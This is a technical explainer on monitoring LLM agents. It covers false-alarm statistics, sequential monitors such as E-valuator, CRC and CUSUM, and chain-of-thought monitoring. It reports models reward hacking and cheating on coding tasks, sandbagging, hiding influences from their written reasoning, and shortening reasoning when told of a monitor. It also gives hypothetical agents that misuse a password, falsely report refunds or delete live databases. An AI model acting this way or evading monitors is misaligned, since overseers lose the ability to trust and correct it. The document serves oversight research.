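q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_(k−1))/R_(k−1))

where ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and an error-free history. Suppose step k is right in 95% of runs, half of all runs are error-free before it, and the correlation is 0.2. The difference is 0.044, so the step is right in 99.4% of runs with an error-free history. Multiplying by 95% would underestimate the chance that the run succeeds.

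The total error is at most the sum of the absolute values of these differences from the second step onwards. This limit is of little use for long runs. In one 20-step example, it exceeds 100% once the correlations reach about 0.13.

When errors cluster in the same runs, the product of the step ratings underestimates the chance that a whole run is correct. If the product is much too high, the likely cause is overconfidence in the ratings, which modelling the dependence between steps won't correct.

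Lin and colleagues found such dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models tested, the product underestimated the share of error-free runs after the first few steps. Linked questions provided weaker evidence, with a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions. In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Combining all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in runs.

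Both propositions assume that a wrong step always makes the run fail. If an agent can repair its mistakes, a developer can compare estimates for the whole run directly with its final outcome.

### Learning confidence from the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a model to predict whether a run succeeded from its complete record. They calculated 48 features from the probabilities the language model had given to the tokens it wrote, including how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, and how many steps there were. Their predictor is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. This simple model suits small samples, and the samples are small because each training example requires a complete run and a judgement of its outcome.

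The table compares the version that selects the most useful features with the agent's own stated confidence, on three sets of questions.

| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, learned predictor | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
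| HLE (very hard academic questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The method greatly improved calibration but improved ranking much less. On HLE, its ECE was 0.031 and its Brier score was 0.09. If agents succeed in 10% of such runs, a constant rating of 10% would have an ECE of 0 and the same Brier score. The predictor's AUROC was 0.644, slightly better than the 0.5 a constant would get. Another model judged whether the runs had succeeded and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so some labels were probably wrong.

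*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tested whether older ways of estimating confidence work for agents that use tools. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, ran five models on 478 tasks from four datasets and compared three kinds of score:

- The probabilities of the tokens in each action, combined across the run.
- The agreement between the run and three repeats of the same task.
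- The model's own judgement of whether the run had succeeded.

How well token probabilities worked depended on how the researchers combined them. On telecom tasks, using only the first action gave an AUROC of 0.23 for Qwen3.5-9B, far worse than guessing, while averaging over all actions gave 0.73. For GPT-4o mini on the same tasks, averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.38.

Agreement between repeated runs was often the best predictor. One version compares the sets of tools used. If the original run looked up an order and issued a refund, and a repeat did both and also sent an email, they share two of three kinds of action, so their agreement score is 0.67. Among the methods that need little extra computation, self-assessment was the best in most cases. It needs only one more request to the model. No method worked reliably for every model and dataset, and the 95% intervals typically extended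 about 0.10 on either side of the AUROC.

Repeating a run is also a practical problem when the agent acts in the outside world, because each repeat might issue another refund. The developer would have to run the repeats in a simulation. Like the learned predictor, these methods mostly judge completed runs, so they are of little use as live monitors.

### The problem of looking repeatedly

A monitor that checks a run many times has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of flagging a sound run and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real checks are usually correlated, so the figure may be lower. A false alarm rate therefore means little unless the developer knows whether it is per check or per run.

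A simple remedy is to divide the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 100 checks, each check could have a rate of 0.05%. But the developer may not know in advance how many steps a run will take, and such a strict threshold could miss errors that make many steps look only moderately suspicious.

Calibrated scores don't guarantee a low false alarm rate, which is the share of runs that would have succeeded but are stopped by the monitor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs would succeed if allowed to finish. A verifier rates 800 runs at 5%, of which 40 would succeed, and 200 at 30%, of which 60 would succeed. Its ratings are calibrated because each one matches the success rate of the runs that receive it. But a monitor that stops every run rated at 5% would stop 40 of the 100 runs that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of 40%.

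### Evidence that accumulates during a run

A test martingale is a running score of the evidence that a run is going wrong. If the run is sound, the score does not grow on average. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at each step that the run is going wrong. If the run is sound, the bets break even on average, so the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich.

Suppose a verifier marks 10% of steps as suspicious in sound runs and 40% in failing ones. A suspicious step is four times as likely in a failing run, so it multiplies the evidence of failure by 0.4/0.1, or 4. Any other step multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. In a sound run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1.

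| Step | Verifier's mark | Evidence after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 |
| 1 | Fine | 0.67 |
| 2 | Suspicious | 2.67 |
| 3 | Suspicious | 10.67 |
| 4 | Fine | 7.11 |
| 5 | Suspicious | 28.44 |

To keep the false alarm rate at or below a, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/a. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20, so this run sets off the alarm at step 5. The limit follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the gambler stops on reaching $20, the average amount held in sound runs is still at most $1, so no more than one sound run in 20 can have reached $20. The limit applies to the whole run, regardless of its length.

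The guarantee holds only if the description of sound runs is accurate. If the verifier actually marks 15% of the steps in sound runs as suspicious, the average multiplier is 1.17 and the evidence grows even when nothing is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tested monitors of this kind in 148 cases where the assumed description was correct, and the false alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit in all of them.

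Evidence can also fall so low that the monitor reacts slowly to a late error. After 20 steps without a suspicious mark, the evidence in this example is 0.0003. Raising it to 20 would then take nine suspicious steps in a row, compared with three at the start.

### Two monitors with a limit on false alarms

E-valuator applies this idea to the scores of any verifier. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, compare how likely a sequence of scores is in failing and successful runs. The evidence after step t is

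M_t = p₀(s₁, …, s_t) / p₁(s₁, …, s_t)

where p₀ is the probability density of the scores in runs that end in a wrong answer and p₁ is the density in runs that end in a right one. If both are known exactly, no other valid test accumulates evidence faster on average in failing runs.

A developer has to estimate this ratio from past runs. E-valuator trains a simple classifier for each step that predicts success from the scores so far. If the classifier predicts success with probability g, and a share π of all runs succeed, the estimated ratio is (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π). With g = 0.2 and π = 0.8, the ratio is 16.

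Errors in the estimated ratio can break the 1/a guarantee, so the method sets its threshold using a separate group of successful runs. It records the highest evidence reached in each run and chooses a threshold that few similar runs should exceed. With the paper's settings, this takes at least 116 successful runs for a 5% limit on false alarms and 765 for a 1% limit. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

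Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, with false alarms limited to 40%.

| Method | Failing runs caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores, threshold of 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Evidence ratio with a variant of the 1/a rule | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
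| Verifier's scores, threshold set from successful runs | 36% | 12% |

Only the last two methods stayed within the limit, and E-valuator caught more than twice as many failing runs as the other. On competition mathematics with a 30% limit, it ended failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. But these limits are far too loose for an agent that handles refunds. They suit a system that abandons unpromising attempts to save computation, though on the mathematics problems E-valuator still used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

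Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether a monitor needs the history of scores at all. Their CRC Monitor, named after conformal risk control, raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below a fixed threshold λ. To set λ, the developer tries different values on n sound runs and chooses the highest one that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) × F(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ a

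where F(λ) is the share of these runs with at least one score below λ. The extra term allows for the chance that the sample understates the true rate. With 99 sound runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may cause at most four false alarms in the sample. The limit then holds on average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample could still give a higher rate. A stricter version controls this risk too, but usually needs more data. The method can also limit missed errors instead of false alarms.

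The paper presents its results as graphs. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, gives these figures:

| Test | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by E-valuator | Average point of alarm, CRC Monitor | Average point of alarm, E-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the run | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
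| Harmful replies, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

In the last test, the CRC Monitor caught fewer harmful conversations than E-valuator but raised its alarms much earlier. Each monitor's average alarm time includes only the conversations it caught, so some of the gap may come from E-valuator catching harder cases that become recognisable only near the end.

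The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice between the two monitors. On FineHarm, the verifier had been trained for exactly this task. On the mathematics problems with Mistral-7B, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's score with the lowest token probability in each step, which requires no extra computation. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, this cut the share of wrong solutions caught from more than 90% to around 50%.

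### Statistical monitors that cost almost nothing

Running a second language model at every step can cost more than running the agent itself. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that takes less than a millisecond per step and trains only on runs without failures. It records the text of each step, the agent's uncertainty and details of its actions, such as the tool used. A small network predicts these values for the next step, and the monitor measures how far the predictions are from the actual values.

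The monitor adds up these surprises with a method called CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the surprise at step t, measured against its normal range, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose κ is 0.5, the alarm level is 5 and the total starts at 0. One step with a surprise of 3 raises the total to 2.5, and ordinary steps then bring it back down. Ten steps in a row with a surprise of 1 raise it to 5 and set off the alarm. Because the total never falls below zero, a long stretch without errors doesn't delay the alarm when an error comes late. The 1/a guarantee doesn't apply, so the developer sets the alarm level from the highest totals in error-free runs.

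In simulations, the monitor detected 71% of failures and raised false alarms in 4.4% of sound runs. The simulator generated the monitor's input without a language model, so these figures show only how the method behaves on the patterns built into the simulator. In a test on real agents, the monitor detected 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 11 of 63 sound runs (17%).

Simple programs did better on the same runs. One recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results and caught 60% of failures without a false alarm. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share caught to 96%. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later set of 120 runs is the fairer test. In that set, the two checks together caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms in 64 sound runs. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate could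 still be as high as 4.7%.

The monitor detected repetitive loops well but usually missed irrelevant documents. A wrong number in a normal format does not change the agent's behaviour, so the monitor cannot detect it. The monitor is therefore a poor defence against many silent errors.

Its alarm level also depended on the model. A monitor fitted to Qwen2.5 7B raised false alarms in 75% of sound runs by Llama 3.1 8B, and its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Refitting it to Llama raised the AUROC to 0.89. On another group's collection of agent runs, the AUROC was 0.75, but the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures when false alarms were limited to 5%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) mentions similar results for a monitor called PrefixGuard, whose good ranking did not ensure useful early alarms at low false alarm rates. Developers therefore need to know the detection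 rate at the false alarm rate they can accept, rather than rely on a high AUROC.

### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

Even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 70% of bad runs and raises a false alarm in 2% of sound ones. In 100,000 runs, it catches 70 of the 100 bad runs and flags 1,998 of the 99,900 sound runs. Only 3.4% of its alarms are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

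pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of bad runs, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate per run. The table shows how it changes in this example.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarms per 100,000 runs | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 2,068 | 3.4% |
| 100% | 2% | 2,098 | 4.8% |
| 70% | 0.2% | 270 | 26% |
| 70% | 0.02% | 90 | 78% |

Perfect detection would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, because nearly all alarms come from sound runs. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate must be about as low as pd, here 0.07%. It takes about 4,300 sound runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this target.

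Published precision figures can be misleading for the same reason. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so it depends on the share of test runs that failed. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that watches a coding agent for repeated cycles of actions. The monitor caught 85.2% of failures with a precision of 86.4%. If half of the test runs failed, it raised false alarms on about 13% of the successful ones. At that rate, less than 1% of its alarms would be real in a service where one run in 1,000 fails.

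### Reviewers and second checks

Reviewing the 2,068 alarms in the first row of the table at ten minutes each would take about 345 hours, or five hours for every bad run found. Reviewers who see about 29 false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss alarms quickly, which is known as alarm fatigue. Hospital staff face the same problem with bedside monitors that frequently sound when a patient needs no help.

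A less sensitive monitor can prevent more damage if it raises fewer false alarms, because reviewers are then more likely to act on the real ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a monitor detects 70% of bad runs, but frequent false alarms have led reviewers to stop only half of the bad runs it flags. They then stop 35% of all bad runs. A monitor with a higher alarm threshold might detect only 50%, but if reviewers stop 95% of those, they stop 47.5% of all bad runs. A developer can measure how reviewers respond by occasionally inserting a known bad run into their queue.

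A second check can remove many false alarms before a person sees them. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of agents' runs and found that it detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of sound runs. If this judge reviewed the 2,068 alarms and its mistakes were independent of the monitor's, it would pass on about 38 real alarms and 104 false ones. The share of real alarms would rise from 3.4% to 27%, but the two stages together would catch only 38% of bad runs.

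Dubey had assumed that the judge would detect 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of sound runs. At those rates, it would pass on 63 real alarms and 40 false ones, which would have made a plan look far better than the measured rates justify. The judge and the monitor also detected different failures. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted information, all of which the monitor caught in the same data. Requiring both to agree would lose most of the failures that only one of them can detect. It is better to give each kind of failure its own check, and to use a second stage that can detect the kinds of failure the first one flags.

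### Choosing and maintaining the threshold

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. At its strictest setting, the coding-agent monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* caught only 11.3% of failures but raised no false alarms in the test. The paper recommends this setting for automatic interventions, such as restarting the agent, and a looser one for alerting a person.

Two runs with the same chance of failure may also need different alarm thresholds, because one may be about to take an irreversible action. Lin and colleagues base the decision to intervene on the intervention advantage, which is the expected benefit of intervening now minus the expected benefit of letting the run continue. This suggests using a higher threshold during reversible work and a lower one just before an irreversible action, when the alarm could pause the agent instead of ending the run.

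Thresholds can also become outdated as tasks, tools and models change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this with simulated robots. A fixed threshold caused false alarms in 8% to 23% of successful runs, depending on the set of tasks, while a continually updated one caused them in 8% or 9%. Under what the paper calls compound drift, failures became frequent and the updated threshold's false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

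The system updated its threshold only after successful runs. In a test on one set of tasks, updating after every run reduced false alarms from 8.2% to 0.5%, but it also reduced the share of failing runs flagged from 94% to 29%, probably because the updates made signs of failure count as normal.

An agent with silent errors could cause the same problem, because some of its apparent successes are failures. The developer therefore needs to confirm outcomes independently before using them to adjust the threshold. Auditing a random sample of runs that raised no alarm would also reveal errors that the monitor missed. If one run in 1,000 is bad and the monitor detects 70% of bad runs, it would take about 3,300 audits on average to find one missed error.

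## Monitoring a model's written reasoning

A check on outputs examines an action that an agent has taken or is about to take, such as making a payment, running a command or sending a message. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the text the model writes before it acts, so it can raise an alarm while the action is still being planned.

Suppose the agent that migrates customer records issues a command to delete a database called customers_2. The command is valid and the agent has permission, so an output check may find nothing wrong. But the agent may have just written that it can't tell whether this is the test copy, and that it will delete the database because the disk is nearly full. Neither the doubt nor the reason appears in the command. Similarly, a refund agent might write that the payment service returned an error and that it will tell the customer the refund went through. A monitor that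 reads this reasoning can catch the silent error before the customer receives the message.

### How to set up a monitor

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, describe a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as the model writes it. The reader is an ordinary language model that follows a detailed prompt and needs no extra training. It works as follows:

1. A program splits the reasoning at each blank line and treats each piece as a step.
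2. The monitor receives the original problem, all the earlier steps and the new step.
3. The prompt lists nine kinds of error and asks whether the new step contains one. It tells the monitor not to recheck earlier steps, and not to flag guesses or questions, because exploring ideas is a normal part of reasoning.
4. The monitor returns a yes or no, the kind of error, its confidence, a quotation of the faulty words and a short explanation.
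5. If the answer is yes, the program stops the model from writing any more.

The nine errors fall into three groups. A model can misread the problem, for example by leaving out a condition. It can reason badly, through invalid logic, a miscalculation or a contradiction. It can also manage its work badly, by looping, drifting from the goal or concluding too early.

Annotators labelled 1,044 chains of reasoning about mathematics problems to find out which of these errors occur naturally. In the harder of the two problem sets, 35% of the errors were misreadings, 35% were invalid logic and 25% were miscalculations. Loops, drift and early conclusions together made up at most 1.7%.

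With Gemini 3 Flash as the reader, the monitor raised a false alarm on 2 of 193 sound chains, or 1.04%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be 3%. Wang and colleagues' main detection figure combines natural errors with those induced by attackers, so it doesn't show how many natural errors the monitor catches.

A developer would have to change several parts of this design for an agent that acts in the world. The developer should ask the monitor about the costly errors on their list, for example whether the agent is about to exceed its authority, act on something it has not verified, or report a success that the tool results contradict. To answer, the monitor needs the agent's permissions, tool results and reasoning.

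In the original design, the model keeps writing while the monitor checks its reasoning. This does no harm if the model is only solving a problem, but an agent could send a payment in that time, so the system should hold any irreversible action until the monitor has finished checking.

Splitting at blank lines can also fail. If a model writes few of them, the monitor receives one very long step and responds late. Limiting the length of each step would prevent this.

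A monitor that rereads the whole history at every step uses a lot of computation. For a chain of 50 steps with 100 tokens each, the model writes 5,000 tokens but the monitor reads 127,500, unless the system can reuse its processing of earlier text. Checking only before consequential actions would take much less computation.

### The case for reading the reasoning

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a fixed series of calculations through the network's layers. If a task needs more consecutive calculations than one pass can perform, the model can write down intermediate results and use them in later passes, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. A reader of the text can therefore see part of the computation itself.

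In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued for using models' written reasoning to oversee AI systems. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, summarise their view as a warning that this is an excellent tool that developers have by luck and could lose. Nothing in machine learning requires models to reason in readable text, and developers may find other methods more efficient.

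The evidence that such monitors work is strongest for deliberate misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which monitors reliably caught leading models cheating on programming tasks. Monitors had mixed results with models that deliberately performed badly on a test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running.

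### Measuring monitorability

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI defined monitorability in 2025 as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. They use three types of test. The examples come from *The First Few Tokens Matter* by Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), who gave the monitor the model's reasoning but not its final answer.

| Type of test | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
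|---|---|---|
| Influence | Why the model gave its answer | Testers add a hint to a science question, and the monitor judges whether the hint affected the answer |
| Process | Which steps the model took | The monitor identifies the theorems that the model used to solve a physics problem |
| Outcome | What the output will be like | Testers remove the chart that a question refers to, and the monitor predicts whether the model will pretend to have read it |

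Influence tests need a correction, because a model may choose the hinted answer without any help from the hint. Let p₁ be the share of runs with the hint in which the model chooses that answer, and p₀ the share without it. The hint must have caused at least this fraction of the hinted answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

If p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 20%, R is two-thirds. A monitor that detects the hint's influence in half of the hinted answers then has a corrected detection rate of 0.5/0.67, or 75%. The corrected rate is capped at 100%.

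The full score, g-mean², also penalises false alarms. It multiplies the corrected detection rate by √(AB), where A is the share of runs without the hint that the monitor correctly does not flag, and B is the same share for runs in which the model saw the hint but chose another answer. If the corrected detection rate is 0.75 and A and B are both 90%, the score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because A and B are both 0.

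Bürger and colleagues object to counting every flag in the second group as a false alarm, because a hint can influence a model even if the model chooses a different answer. They therefore report only the corrected detection rate. But a model could achieve a perfect rate by claiming that everything in the prompt influenced it, so a developer still needs to measure false alarms.

A developer can run a similar test on the refund agent by putting an outdated refund policy in its memory for half of the runs. The difference in wrong refunds between the two halves gives R. The developer can then see how often the monitor identifies the old policy as the cause.

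### Five conditions for useful monitoring

A monitorability score does not show why a monitor fails. Davies and Bearman list five conditions that must hold for monitoring to work, and propose a measure of each for developers to publish.

| Condition | What can go wrong | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning and needs it for complex work | The network does more of the reasoning internally | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of the model's design |
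| People can read the reasoning | The text drifts into compressed or unnatural language | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| The reasoning reflects the computation | The text justifies an answer the model had already reached, or conceals what matters | Results from several tests of faithfulness, before and after the last stage of training |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or the text misleads it | Share of harmful actions that escape the monitoring system |
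| Reading the reasoning adds something to watching actions | The text has become uninformative, or monitors of actions have improved | Detection with actions only, reasoning only, and both |

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. Testing this takes several methods. A tester can add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. If altering or removing the reasoning does not change the answer, the model may not have used it. If paraphrasing the reasoning makes the model less accurate, the original wording may have carried information that a reader would miss.

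Davies and Bearman suggest comparing a language model's legibility ratings with people's before using the model to score legibility. These scores don't measure faithfulness, since legible text can still be false.

The last measure, uplift, is the most useful for a purchasing decision. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful runs from actions alone and 85% when it also reads the reasoning, at the same false alarm rate. The uplift is 25 percentage points. If another model's reasoning adds only two points, reading it may not be worth the computation.

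Davies and Bearman chose their measures by scoring 21 candidates on qualities such as informativeness and ease of reporting. Two authors assigned the scores, so the ranking depends partly on their judgement. The framework doesn't measure whether the monitor covers all of a system's activity. This is a serious omission for a developer, because a monitor can't catch anything in runs it doesn't read.

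### What the reasoning can leave out

Several studies have found that a hint or bias can strongly affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. One possible explanation is that the questions were easy enough for the model to work out its answer before writing anything, and then write a plausible justification. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning becomes monitorable when a model needs it to reach its answer.

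Bürger and colleagues found that this condition is not enough. They distinguish four levels of necessity, each stricter than the one before, and illustrate them with a model that diagnoses patients and a monitor that has to tell whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

| Level | What is true of the written reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need it to reach the answer | The diagnosis is obvious |
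| 1 | The model needs it to reach the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values first, but can then take age into account in one forward pass |
| 2 | The model needs it to take age into account | Age slightly shifts many steps of the reasoning |
| 3 | The model has to spend many consecutive forward passes mainly on age | The model works through what the patient's age implies |

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and records of patients with thyroid conditions. The model had to choose among ten diagnoses using 22 facts about each patient. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without reasoning. They removed one fact at a time from the prompt and compared how often the model was right with and without that fact. Each estimate used up to 2,000 samples of reasoning.

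By the formula for R, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either fact. Another language model judged whether the reasoning used them, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels in 93% to 95% of cases. Age and sex also had effects in a second medical dataset that the reasoning mostly did not mention.

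The researchers also tested whether the two facts affected only the final choice. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, up to the point where it had settled on a diagnosis, then added the fact to the prompt and had the model answer immediately. When added this late, a patient's sex had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine field about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning, even though a reader could not see it there.

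These were harmless influences on models with at most 31 billion weights, so the failure rates may not carry over to dangerous plans by larger models. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at the highest level, where a model has to think about something for many consecutive passes. Their experiments don't test this, but if they are right, a monitor should be more likely to notice a detailed plan to obtain a password than a slight tendency to refuse refunds to certain customers. A developer can test for such a tendency directly by changing the customer's details and comparing the agent's decisions.

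### How training changes the reasoning

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Davies and Bearman warn that lowering the score when the reasoning contains a bad intention can teach a model to stop writing about the intention while continuing to act on it. Training on a monitor's alarms may therefore make the monitor less useful. The reasoning can also influence scores by accident, and OpenAI researchers published an investigation of this problem in May 2026.

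Yan and Hewitt found that reasoning can become uninformative even when the score depends only on the output. They trained three models on three tasks with a reward that contradicted the purpose of the task:

| Task | Purpose | What the faulty reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring a response by Gemini to one by Claude |
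| Programming | Pass all the tests | Passing some tests and failing at least one |

They also trained a copy of each model with the correct reward. The models trained with the faulty reward produced the unwanted behaviour in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for the copies. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the runs with unwanted behaviour. In the writing task, models reasoned mainly about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

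A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained useful evidence, such as a draft of the faulty program. In the judging task, it caught no more cases than a weaker one. The problem also did not depend on an open conflict between the instructions and the reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the instructions, the average g-mean² in the writing task was 0.19, about the same as with the limit (0.21).

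Yan and Hewitt deliberately chose rewards that were badly wrong, so their 18% is not an estimate for ordinary products. They also didn't give their monitor the output, and a program that counted words would have caught every violation in the writing task. The experiment is therefore a strong argument for checking outputs as well as reasoning.

They also tested a remedy in which another language model examined sample outputs and their rewards and described what the reward seemed to favour. The researchers then repeated the training with this description in half of the prompts, so that the models learned to mention it in their reasoning. The share of unwanted runs that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%, and the average g-mean² rose from 0.13 to 0.37. However, the unwanted behaviour still occurred in 79% of runs, and false alarms on correctly trained models increased, most in the judging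 task. The method is therefore better suited to discovering a faulty reward than to making a deployed model safe.

### Whether control over the reasoning is a warning sign

A model that can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning might also be able to leave out what a monitor needs. Researchers call the ability to follow such instructions controllability, and measure it by asking the model, for example, to avoid a certain word, number every sentence or reason in Spanish.

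Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models on eight such instructions and six monitorability tests. The relationship between how well models followed an instruction and how monitorable they were varied by instruction and test. In the physics test, models that were better at adding text or changing its style tended to be more monitorable, with rank correlations from 0.29 to 0.74. Models that were better at leaving things out tended to be less monitorable, with correlations of −0.55 for avoiding a word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person. In a test of moral judgements, all eight correlations were positive. Several other tests showed only weak relationships.

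With twelve models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so most of these results could be due to chance. Nearly all the models also scored close to the maximum on two tests and close to the minimum on another, so their ranking is unreliable. A developer who sees that a new model has greater control over its reasoning should therefore test the monitor again, but cannot tell from the control score alone how much worse the monitor will perform.

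### Current practice at the leading developers

According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported that its newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. At most output lengths, even a monitor with full context did significantly worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning. Press reports attributed this to a design that repeats some of the network's internal calculations, but OpenAI had not categorically confirmed it.

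Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for control over its reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions, and saw no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning. A model can become better behaved while becoming harder to monitor, but its developer then has less evidence to confirm the good behaviour.

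Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that, in one test, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which leaves less text to monitor. OpenAI still promised additional monitoring of Astra's reasoning in deployment. Six days after release, it expanded its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

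Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but still legible and informative. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, Google DeepMind found no more control than in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models and reported slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. Its audits still found unfaithful reasoning, although the scores were improving.

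Davies and Bearman checked what the three companies had published by mid-October 2026. They rated all three as fully reporting uplift and partly reporting the other four measures. The companies use different tests and definitions, so a buyer cannot rank their models by comparing the published numbers. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests because they lack the raw reasoning, although participating developers shared it with METR for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026.

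Monitoring also has to cover the right runs. Davies and Bearman mention exercises that found weaknesses in coverage, including one by METR in October 2026 on OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also warn that a monitor may accept a mistaken justification in the reasoning, even if the model is not trying to mislead it. For example, an agent that repeatedly writes that it is in a simulation could persuade the monitor that a real system is part of the simulation.

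### Which costly errors to assign to this monitor

A chain-of-thought monitor is most useful when the agent considers the dangerous part of an action before taking it, and much less useful when the agent doesn't notice that anything is wrong. The table applies this distinction to errors in the refund and migration examples.

| Error | What the reasoning is likely to reveal | What should stand behind the monitor |
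|---|---|---|
| The agent uses another employee's password | The plan and the obstacle that led to it | Credentials that the agent cannot reach |
| The agent deletes a database without knowing whether it is live | The doubt, if the agent writes it down | A person's approval, and backups that the agent cannot delete |
| The agent reports a refund that it never issued | The failed payment, if the agent noticed it | A program that compares the message with the payment records |
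| The agent reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April | Nothing unusual | A test on records with known dates |
| A web service returns a wrong number in a normal reply | Nothing unusual | A comparison with a second source |
| The agent treats some customers less favourably | Probably nothing | Repeated runs with the customers' details changed |

The protections in the last column don't depend on what the model writes, so most of them would still work if a new version wrote less or gave a false account of its reasons. They also apply when the monitor raises no alarm because the reasoning contains no warning. For irreversible actions, the system can ask a person for approval when the reasoning is missing or unusually short.

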